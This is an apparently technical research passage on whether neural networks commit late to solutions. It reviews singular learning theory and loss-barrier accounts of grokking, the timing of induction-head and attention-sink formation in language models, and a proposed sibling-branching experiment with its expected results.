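In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as a move between competing basins, both with almost no training loss. They have retitled the paper since its first version, and the current title emphasises which basin is preferred, but the conclusion still describes a phase transition between basins.

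Singular learning theory studies models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how much room there is around a solution. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^c, where c is the coefficient. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 100^c, so a solution with a lower coefficient has far more low-loss weights around it. For n training examples, the theory gives each basin a free energy of about

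F = nL + c log n,

where L is its average loss. Bayesian statistics prefers the basin with the lower free energy, which is the one with the lower coefficient if both fit the data equally well.

Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. On average it rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy stayed nearly constant and validation accuracy rose sharply. This is consistent with a move from a more complex region to a simpler one. The decline continued after accuracy levelled off.

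The evidence that grokking lowers the coefficient comes from Cullen and colleagues' measured curves rather than their formulas. For a network of width 1,024, the formulas give a coefficient of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising solution, the opposite of the measured order. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so counts fewer adjustable weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a generalising network would have a lower coefficient if it effectively used fewer neurons.

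They did not measure the loss between the two basins, and they state that their theory does not describe how SGD moves from one to the other. A flat training loss between a memorising and a grokked checkpoint would not contradict their claims.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which generalising weights also occupied a much larger volume than memorising ones. The number of accessible states did not collapse between the two, as it would have if the network had to pass through a narrow gap. The training loss also fell steadily, and the analysis attributed the delay in generalisation to weak gradients moving the weights slowly.

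### Regions that only partly overlap

The curved paths that Tian and colleagues found between grokked networks kept the loss below 0.0015 on the whole table of sums, with little variation across ten repetitions. Since no example can have a negative loss, the average loss on the half used for training was below about 0.003. They conjecture that all the grokked networks for this task form one connected region.

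These paths join generalising networks to each other, so they do not show what lies between a memorising network and a generalising one. Tian and colleagues' account does not require a ridge there, because the run can keep reducing its training loss until it reaches the overlap with the validation region. Their recipe used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have kept the network moving. It did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

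Their main evidence is the data split described earlier, which prevents grokking by keeping 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 on the same side. They measured coverage, the share of unordered pairs that appear in the training set in at least one order. A random half of the table covers about 75% of the pairs, and the symmetric half covers 50%. As they relaxed the symmetry rule, grokking returned between 65% and 68% coverage. When they shrank a random training set, grokking disappeared between 70% and 64%.

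The close match suggests that grokking depends on how much information the training set contains about the rule. It is weaker evidence for the geometry, because a network with too little information should fail to generalise under almost any explanation. A more specific test would look for a path with low training loss from a network that failed on the symmetric split to one that generalises on the whole table. If the training region is connected, such a path should exist even though training never found it.

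### Testing an escape rate

If a network has to cross a ridge, the waiting-time formula of Ersoy and Wiesner should apply. In their linear networks, where they could locate the ridge exactly, the waiting times implied an effective barrier of about 0.15, far above the lowest ridge in their calculated loss. The effective barrier was higher because a network with 170 weights can wander in many directions that don't lead over the ridge. So even a correctly measured ridge may be a poor guide to how long the network stays on the plateau.

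Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran a similar test on real grokking, with the hypothesis that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and plotted the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support, although the formula as printed implies an upward one.

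The larger problem is that an escape rate depends on the height of the ridge, not on the difference in energy between the two ends. Suppose a network starts at an energy of 5 and ends at 1. It must climb by 1 if the ridge is at 6 and by 15 if the ridge is at 20. With a noise strength of 1, the wait is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times longer with the higher ridge, even though the difference between the ends is 4 in both cases. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the height of this barrier to future work. The analysis also excludes the 332 networks that did not grok, some of which may only have been slow to do so.

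A second experiment, on 60 tiny networks that learn to store several features in few dimensions, gave an upward slope. The slope turned downward when Lakkapragada used a different rule for detecting transitions, so the result was inconclusive. Neither experiment is good evidence for or against a ridge.

### Where the accounts really disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "basin". Cullen and colleagues use it for the region around a solution with its own learning coefficient, and two such regions can meet without a ridge between them. Ersoy and Wiesner's escape account requires a valley enclosed by ridges. The interpretation that both algorithms share the same weights is incompatible with a jump between enclosed valleys but compatible with a gradual fall in the learning coefficient. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also describes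 grokking as an escape, but the obstacle it measures is curvature that grows at right angles to the run's path. This resembles a valley whose sides become steeper, though the loss along its floor could stay flat.

The accounts disagree on whether the training loss must rise along the path that training takes. Ersoy and Wiesner's mechanism requires this rise and noise to push the network over it, so it cannot explain full-batch grokking, though it may operate in some minibatch runs. The accounts also disagree on whether a general circuit grows throughout the plateau. It did in modular addition, but in the parity-matching runs from the previous section, the measures of the general rule barely moved until just before the jump. The answer may depend on the task.

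A ridge on the long straight line would not distinguish the accounts, since all of them are consistent with the run following a curve. The chain of short lines is more useful, especially if the experimenter also records the restricted and excluded losses along it.

| Account | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Gradual shift between two algorithms | Training loss stays low on every short line, while the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss falls smoothly |
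| Basins of different complexity | Training loss stays low, and the learning coefficient is clearly lower after grokking than on the plateau |
| Partly overlapping regions | Training loss stays low, and changing the data split changes where on the route the test loss drops |
| Escape over a ridge | Training loss rises on a short line just before the jump, in run after run, and stronger noise shortens the wait |

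The first three results could all occur in the same run, in which case these accounts would be describing different aspects of one process.

Training from points on the line can test another meaning of "basin", the set of starting points from which training reaches the same solution. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* does this with two independent grokking runs, rotating one network's weights part of the way towards the other's while keeping their overall size fixed, then continuing training. The final circuit resembled the original network's over a wide range of mixtures, then switched to the other network's over a narrow range. An experimenter could do the same with a plateau checkpoint and a grokked checkpoint from a single run. If training from mixtures near the plateau checkpoint, and from random changes of the same small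 size to that checkpoint, always leads to the parent run's frequencies, the run had probably settled on those frequencies by then, even if a ridge lies further along the line.

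## Branching around induction-head formation

Like grokking, induction-head formation changes a network's behaviour abruptly, but no plateau precedes it. A language model in pretraining usually sees each passage once, so it has little chance to memorise, and its training and held-out losses fall together. Loss barriers are therefore simpler to measure than in grokking, because the two losses give nearly the same result. However, training never appears finished before the change, which in grokking is the obvious sign that the transition is late. Induction-head formation is late only if the run had already settled into a region of the loss landscape when the heads formed.

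### How early the heads form

Olsson and colleagues' estimate that the phase change happens 1–2% of the way through training applies only to their large models. Their small models trained for about 10 billion tokens and went through the change at roughly 1–3 billion, or 10–30% of the way through.

Xu followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the right earlier token at least 50 times the attention that an even spread would give. The table shows the first checkpoint with at least three such heads, and when half of all heads had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text.

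| Model | Training length (tokens) | Three induction heads by | Half of heads are attention sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion (2%) | 300 billion (100%) |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion (0.8%) | 264 billion (8.7%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,117 billion | 20 billion (0.4%) | 419 billion (8.2%) |

Each row describes a single run, and Xu lists only eight or nine checkpoints per model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier.

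If these language models became stable at about the same point as the larger image classifiers, 1.5–20% of the way through training, their induction heads would form before or near the stability point. Siblings branched before formation could then separate for reasons unrelated to induction. The comparison is loose because nobody has measured the stability point of these language models.

The share of training also depends on the recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes and passage lengths. They found that induction heads start to form after about

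steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of a passage in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts formation at about step 2,800 for a batch of 16 and step 780 for a batch of 512. In a run of one billion tokens, those steps are 5% and 41% of the way through training, so an experimenter can make the transition early or late by choosing the batch size. But batch size also changes the strength of SGD noise, and probably the stability point with it, so the experimenter has to measure both in the same model.

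### Attention sinks as a stronger test

In OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks took over after about 11 and 21 times as many tokens, respectively, as induction heads took to appear. This was 8–9% of the way through training, later than the stability points of the small image classifiers but earlier than those of the ImageNet networks. A barrier between siblings branched just before the sinks formed would therefore be better evidence of a late decision than a barrier between siblings branched around induction-head formation.

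OLMo is the best candidate for branching because its change was sharp. The share of heads that were sinks was 0% at 52 billion tokens, 7% at 117 billion and 70% at 264 billion. The share rose gradually in OLMoE and Pythia, so they have no clear moment to branch around. An OLMo sibling branched at 117 billion tokens would need another 147 billion tokens to get past the change, about half of Pythia's training run.

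A small model would need less compute, but a two-layer model probably would not work, because Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any of the three models at any checkpoint.

Finding that siblings share many sink heads would also show very little. By the end of training, 202 of OLMo's 256 heads passed Xu's stricter test for sinks, and two unrelated networks that each turned 202 random heads into sinks would share about 159 of them.

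### When the heads form and which heads they are

No published experiment appears to branch runs around induction-head formation and measure the barriers between sibling runs. The most similar studies repeat whole runs from new seeds, alter the data or the network during training, or follow a single run closely.

These studies suggest that the timing of induction-head formation varies little between runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each, and the formation step barely changed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes from ten seeds each, varying both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. Across sizes and seeds, the models began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. This evidence is indirect, because they infer the link to induction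 heads from token counts in other studies. The nearest checkpoints, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, are also too far apart to date the change closely.

Runs from different seeds agreed most on multiple-choice questions at about step 1,000, around when induction heads normally form. Agreement reached 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The models may have agreed at the peak only because they had all learned the same few simple patterns, but their answers did become less alike afterwards.

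Some later variants of these models change only the starting weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses such runs at 160 million parameters. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning changed over time in much the same way whichever factor varied, with slightly more variation from data order. Two runs with the same starting weights and different data orders are siblings branched at step 0, and the barriers between them would be a useful baseline for later branch points.

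Changing the training data can shift when induction heads form, but only if the experimenter selects the right passages. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training passages contributed most to forming a given head in Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form, in some cases starting from the official checkpoints. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating the same number of random passages had almost no effect. In every case the heads' scores eventually reached similar levels.

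The random changes resemble SGD noise, so the result suggests that ordinary noise rarely decides whether induction heads form. Chen and colleagues tracked the scores of particular heads and did not compare regions of the loss landscape, so two copies with equal scores could still have a loss barrier between them.

Which heads end up doing this is much less predictable. Xu notes that in an earlier study of a 51-million-parameter model, the heads that carried out a given skill differed across six seeds. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show why such differences are possible in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in its second layer. Each sequence contained two labelled images followed by a third that matched one of them, and the model had to label the third. The labels changed at random between sequences,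 so the model could only succeed by copying from context. Accuracy stayed at 50% while the model guessed between the two labels, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and head 3 was the first and strongest. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head switched on throughout. Every head learned the task alone, though later than the full network did. Head 3 was again the fastest, which suggests that the starting weights gave it a lead, but the rest of the order changed. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone, possibly because head 3 helped it in the full network.

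The same mechanism could form in many of the network's heads, which seem to race to form it. Singh and colleagues did not vary the batch order from a shared checkpoint, so they did not test whether noise can change which head wins. Noise can widen an existing gap between two heads but cannot create one, because heads with identical weights receive identical gradients from every batch. Siblings are therefore most likely to end up with different induction heads if two heads are nearly tied at the branch point.

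Singh and colleagues also held chosen parts of the circuit at set values during training, a method they call clamping. They identified three parts that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the sudden jump. One part copies the label to the output, a step that earlier accounts had treated as easy. A branch point just before the jump may therefore come after much of the circuit has formed, as in grokking.

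Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer with one head per layer. Three quantities are enough to build the induction head, and they always emerge in the same order. But the mechanism can form in only one place in that model, and the proof assumes training without noise, so the model cannot represent heads competing to form it.

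### Several formation steps in one run

Work on the stages of training suggests that describing induction-head formation as a single step is a simplification. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure from the previous section. The model learned common word pairs and then longer phrases. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

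Previous-token heads supply the labels that induction heads look up, so branching a run after the previous-token heads form but before the induction heads do separates two possible choices, one of which heads take the first role and one of which take the second. If the siblings form the same induction heads, the previous-token heads may have helped determine them. However, Singh and colleagues found that any of three previous-token heads could serve several induction heads, so the earlier layer may not determine which induction heads form.

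*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual heads of the same kind of model. The model had two induction heads, which formed several thousand steps apart and specialised differently. Removing the later one hurt predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in computer code. Siblings could therefore share the first head but differ in the second, or in how the two specialise.

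The number of heads that compete to become induction heads may also depend on the task. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small language model in which only the heads that would become induction heads showed rising scores, while the others stayed inactive. It looks as if the outcome was already settled, whereas heads competed in Singh and colleagues' network. But this is a single run, and the scores cannot show whether other heads would have become induction heads under different noise.

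In larger models, the set of induction heads changes after formation. Xu identified the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any and again at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads found at either checkpoint were found at both. In Pythia, removing the heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10 percentage points at the time of formation but had no effect at the end of training, when those heads had become attention sinks. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads also lost the pattern, but they took on a supporting role, finding earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still hurt performance. Siblings that share their induction heads soon after formation could therefore have different ones much later.

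### A small change to a language model

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, come closest to branching a language model at many points in training. They trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps, copied it at ten checkpoints, changed one copy very slightly and trained both on the same later batches. When they changed the weights by about one part in 100,000 at step 2,000, the two copies' most likely next tokens differed 36% of the time after 200 more steps. The same change at step 4,000 had little effect. After 1,000 steps, the copies differed about 27% of the time for the change at step 2,000 and 1–1.5% for the change at step 4,000. Their average losses never differed by more than 0.06 nats.

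The sensitive period fell in the middle of training, between steps 1,500 and 3,500 in three seeds. Liu and colleagues did not track induction heads or measure barriers, so it is unclear whether this period coincides with a transition. The learning rate is a simpler explanation, since its correlation with how far the copies' updates diverged was 0.98 across the ten checkpoints. Experiments around induction-head formation should therefore hold the learning rate constant, because the effect of a falling learning rate could be mistaken for the outcome becoming settled. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with when the heads formed.

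### A worked experiment

A two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer is the smallest standard model in which this question makes sense. Its induction heads form in the second layer, as Olsson and colleagues found in their attention-only models, so there are eight candidate positions. With 3 million parameters, a checkpoint that includes Adam's two running averages takes about 36 megabytes. The experimenter can therefore save 200 checkpoints in about 7 gigabytes and does not have to train each parent twice.

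The experiment trains five parents from different random starts and finds the step F at which induction heads form in each. F can be defined as the first step at which the best induction score reaches half its later maximum and stays at least that high for three evaluations. Aoyama and colleagues instead use the point where the score starts to rise, which comes earlier. Four siblings branch from each parent at each of 50%, 90%, 100%, 110% and 200% of F. The siblings differ only in the order of the remaining text.

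| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 5 parents × 5 branch points × 4 siblings | 100 |
| Sibling pairs | 5 × 5 × 6 pairs among four siblings | 150 |
| Loss evaluations | 150 pairs × 51 points on each line | 7,650 |
| Independent units | Parents | 5 |

Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests that F will be near step 2,800 with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, although they fitted it to a different architecture. The branch points would then be steps 1,400, 2,520, 2,800, 3,080 and 5,600. Training every sibling for 4F more steps would take about 18 billion tokens in total, fewer than two of Olsson and colleagues' small-model runs used. The siblings should also be compared at the same absolute step, 4.5F, which they all reach.

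The induction score uses a sequence of N random tokens followed by the same sequence again. If a(i, j) is the attention that a head gives from position i to position j, the score is

score = Σ a(i, i − N + 1) / (N − 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. At position 6, the second A, the formula uses the attention to position 2, the B that followed the first A. A perfect induction head scores 1. With N = 50, the length Aoyama and colleagues use, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same formula with sequences of 1,000 tokens.

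The score measures only where a head attends, so the experiment also needs ablations, which remove a head and measure how much worse the model does. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* describes removing a head by blocking its attention or by replacing its attention scores with their mean. For comparison, it also removes random heads with low induction scores.

Removing one head at a time can mislead. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads compensated. Keeping one second-layer head and removing the other seven was more informative. For each sibling, the experimenter can remove each of the 16 heads individually, then keep only one of the eight second-layer heads at a time, which makes 24 tests per network and 2,400 in all. Each test measures the loss on the second half of repeated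 random sequences.

Two siblings have the same induction heads if the same positions matter in these tests. If two unrelated networks each have one main induction head, it will be in the same position in both one time in eight. It would be in the same position in four unrelated networks about one time in 512.

### Barriers with and without head alignment

The experimenter needs to measure the barrier on both ordinary held-out text and repeated random sequences, because the average loss on ordinary text can hide damage to induction. Each measurement is needed with the heads in their original order and with one sibling's heads reordered to match the other's, which makes 30,600 loss evaluations. It is better to match heads by what they do, because different weights inside a head can produce the same behaviour. To match two heads, the experimenter can compare the products of their query and key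 weights, which determine where they attend, and the products of their value and output weights, which determine what they copy.

Alignment could make a large difference here. Suppose sibling A's induction head is in position 3, sibling B's is in position 6, and the other position is unused in each sibling, with weights near zero. At the midpoint, both heads have half their original weights. Attention scores depend on the product of query and key weights, so they fall to a quarter.

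If the right token normally leads 50 other tokens by 10 points, the head gives it 99.8% of its attention. With a lead of only 2.5 points, the head gives it 20%. The head's output also passes through two halved sets of weights, which cut it to a quarter. Each head therefore copies the right token with about 5% of its normal strength, and the two together with 10%. The midpoint has almost lost the skill, even though both siblings have it. Moving B's head into position 3 would remove the barrier. In grokked networks, by contrast, two separate circuits can both survive at the midpoint, as in the earlier example.

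The ten pairs of parents give an upper reference value for these barriers, and an unchanged copy of each parent gives a lower one. The experimenter must decide in advance when to call two siblings separated. One reasonable rule is that their barrier must exceed a tenth of the median barrier between parents.

With four siblings, the number of separated pairs also shows how they split. If one sibling differs from the other three, three of the six pairs are separated. An even split separates four pairs, and four different outcomes separate all six. If only one or two pairs are separated, the siblings do not form clean groups, and the threshold is probably dividing a continuous range.

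### What would count as late commitment

If the network commits late, there should be barriers between siblings branched at 50% or 90% of F, but not between siblings branched at 200%. That pattern alone is too weak as evidence, because barriers usually shrink as the branch point moves later, whether or not the network is about to change. Three further conditions would tie the result to induction heads.

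Just before the heads form, the siblings branched at 50% should still be connected. This is a weak check because they will have had little time to separate, but a barrier would show that the run was still unsettled for reasons other than the heads. Later, the barrier should appear on tokens that complete a repeated pattern and be absent or much smaller on the rest of the text. The drop in the barrier should also move when the transition moves. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads form earlier by changing the architecture so that a head could look up each token by the one before it, without help from an earlier layer. If the branch point after which siblings stay connected also comes earlier, general settling is a less likely explanation.

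| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No barrier at any branch point, and the same heads carry out induction | Early commitment, with the heads already chosen by half of F |
| Barriers at 50% and 90% on repeated patterns only, even after head alignment, and none at 200% | Late commitment |
| The same barriers, but head alignment removes them | The position of the heads was open late, but the siblings found equivalent solutions |
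| Barriers at 50% and 90% on all kinds of text | The run had not yet reached its stability point, so the transition is not late in this model |
| No barrier at 50% or 90%, but different heads carry out induction | The siblings share a region but divide the work differently |
| Barriers still present at 200% | Something that settles after the first induction head, possibly a second one |

The branches at 100% and 110% narrow down when the change happens. Their results need to be interpreted using the step at which each head forms, because a second induction head may form much later than the first, as it did in Wang and colleagues' model. A barrier at 110% could reflect differences in which head becomes the second one.

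This design is a pilot because it uses only five parents, half the minimum suggested earlier. If the barrier were equally likely to be larger at 90% or at 110%, it would be larger at 90% in all five parents about 3% of the time and in at least four about 19% of the time. Anything short of unanimity would therefore be inconclusive. A null result would be even weaker evidence, because siblings staying connected in all five parents would still be compatible with separation in up to 45% of parents.
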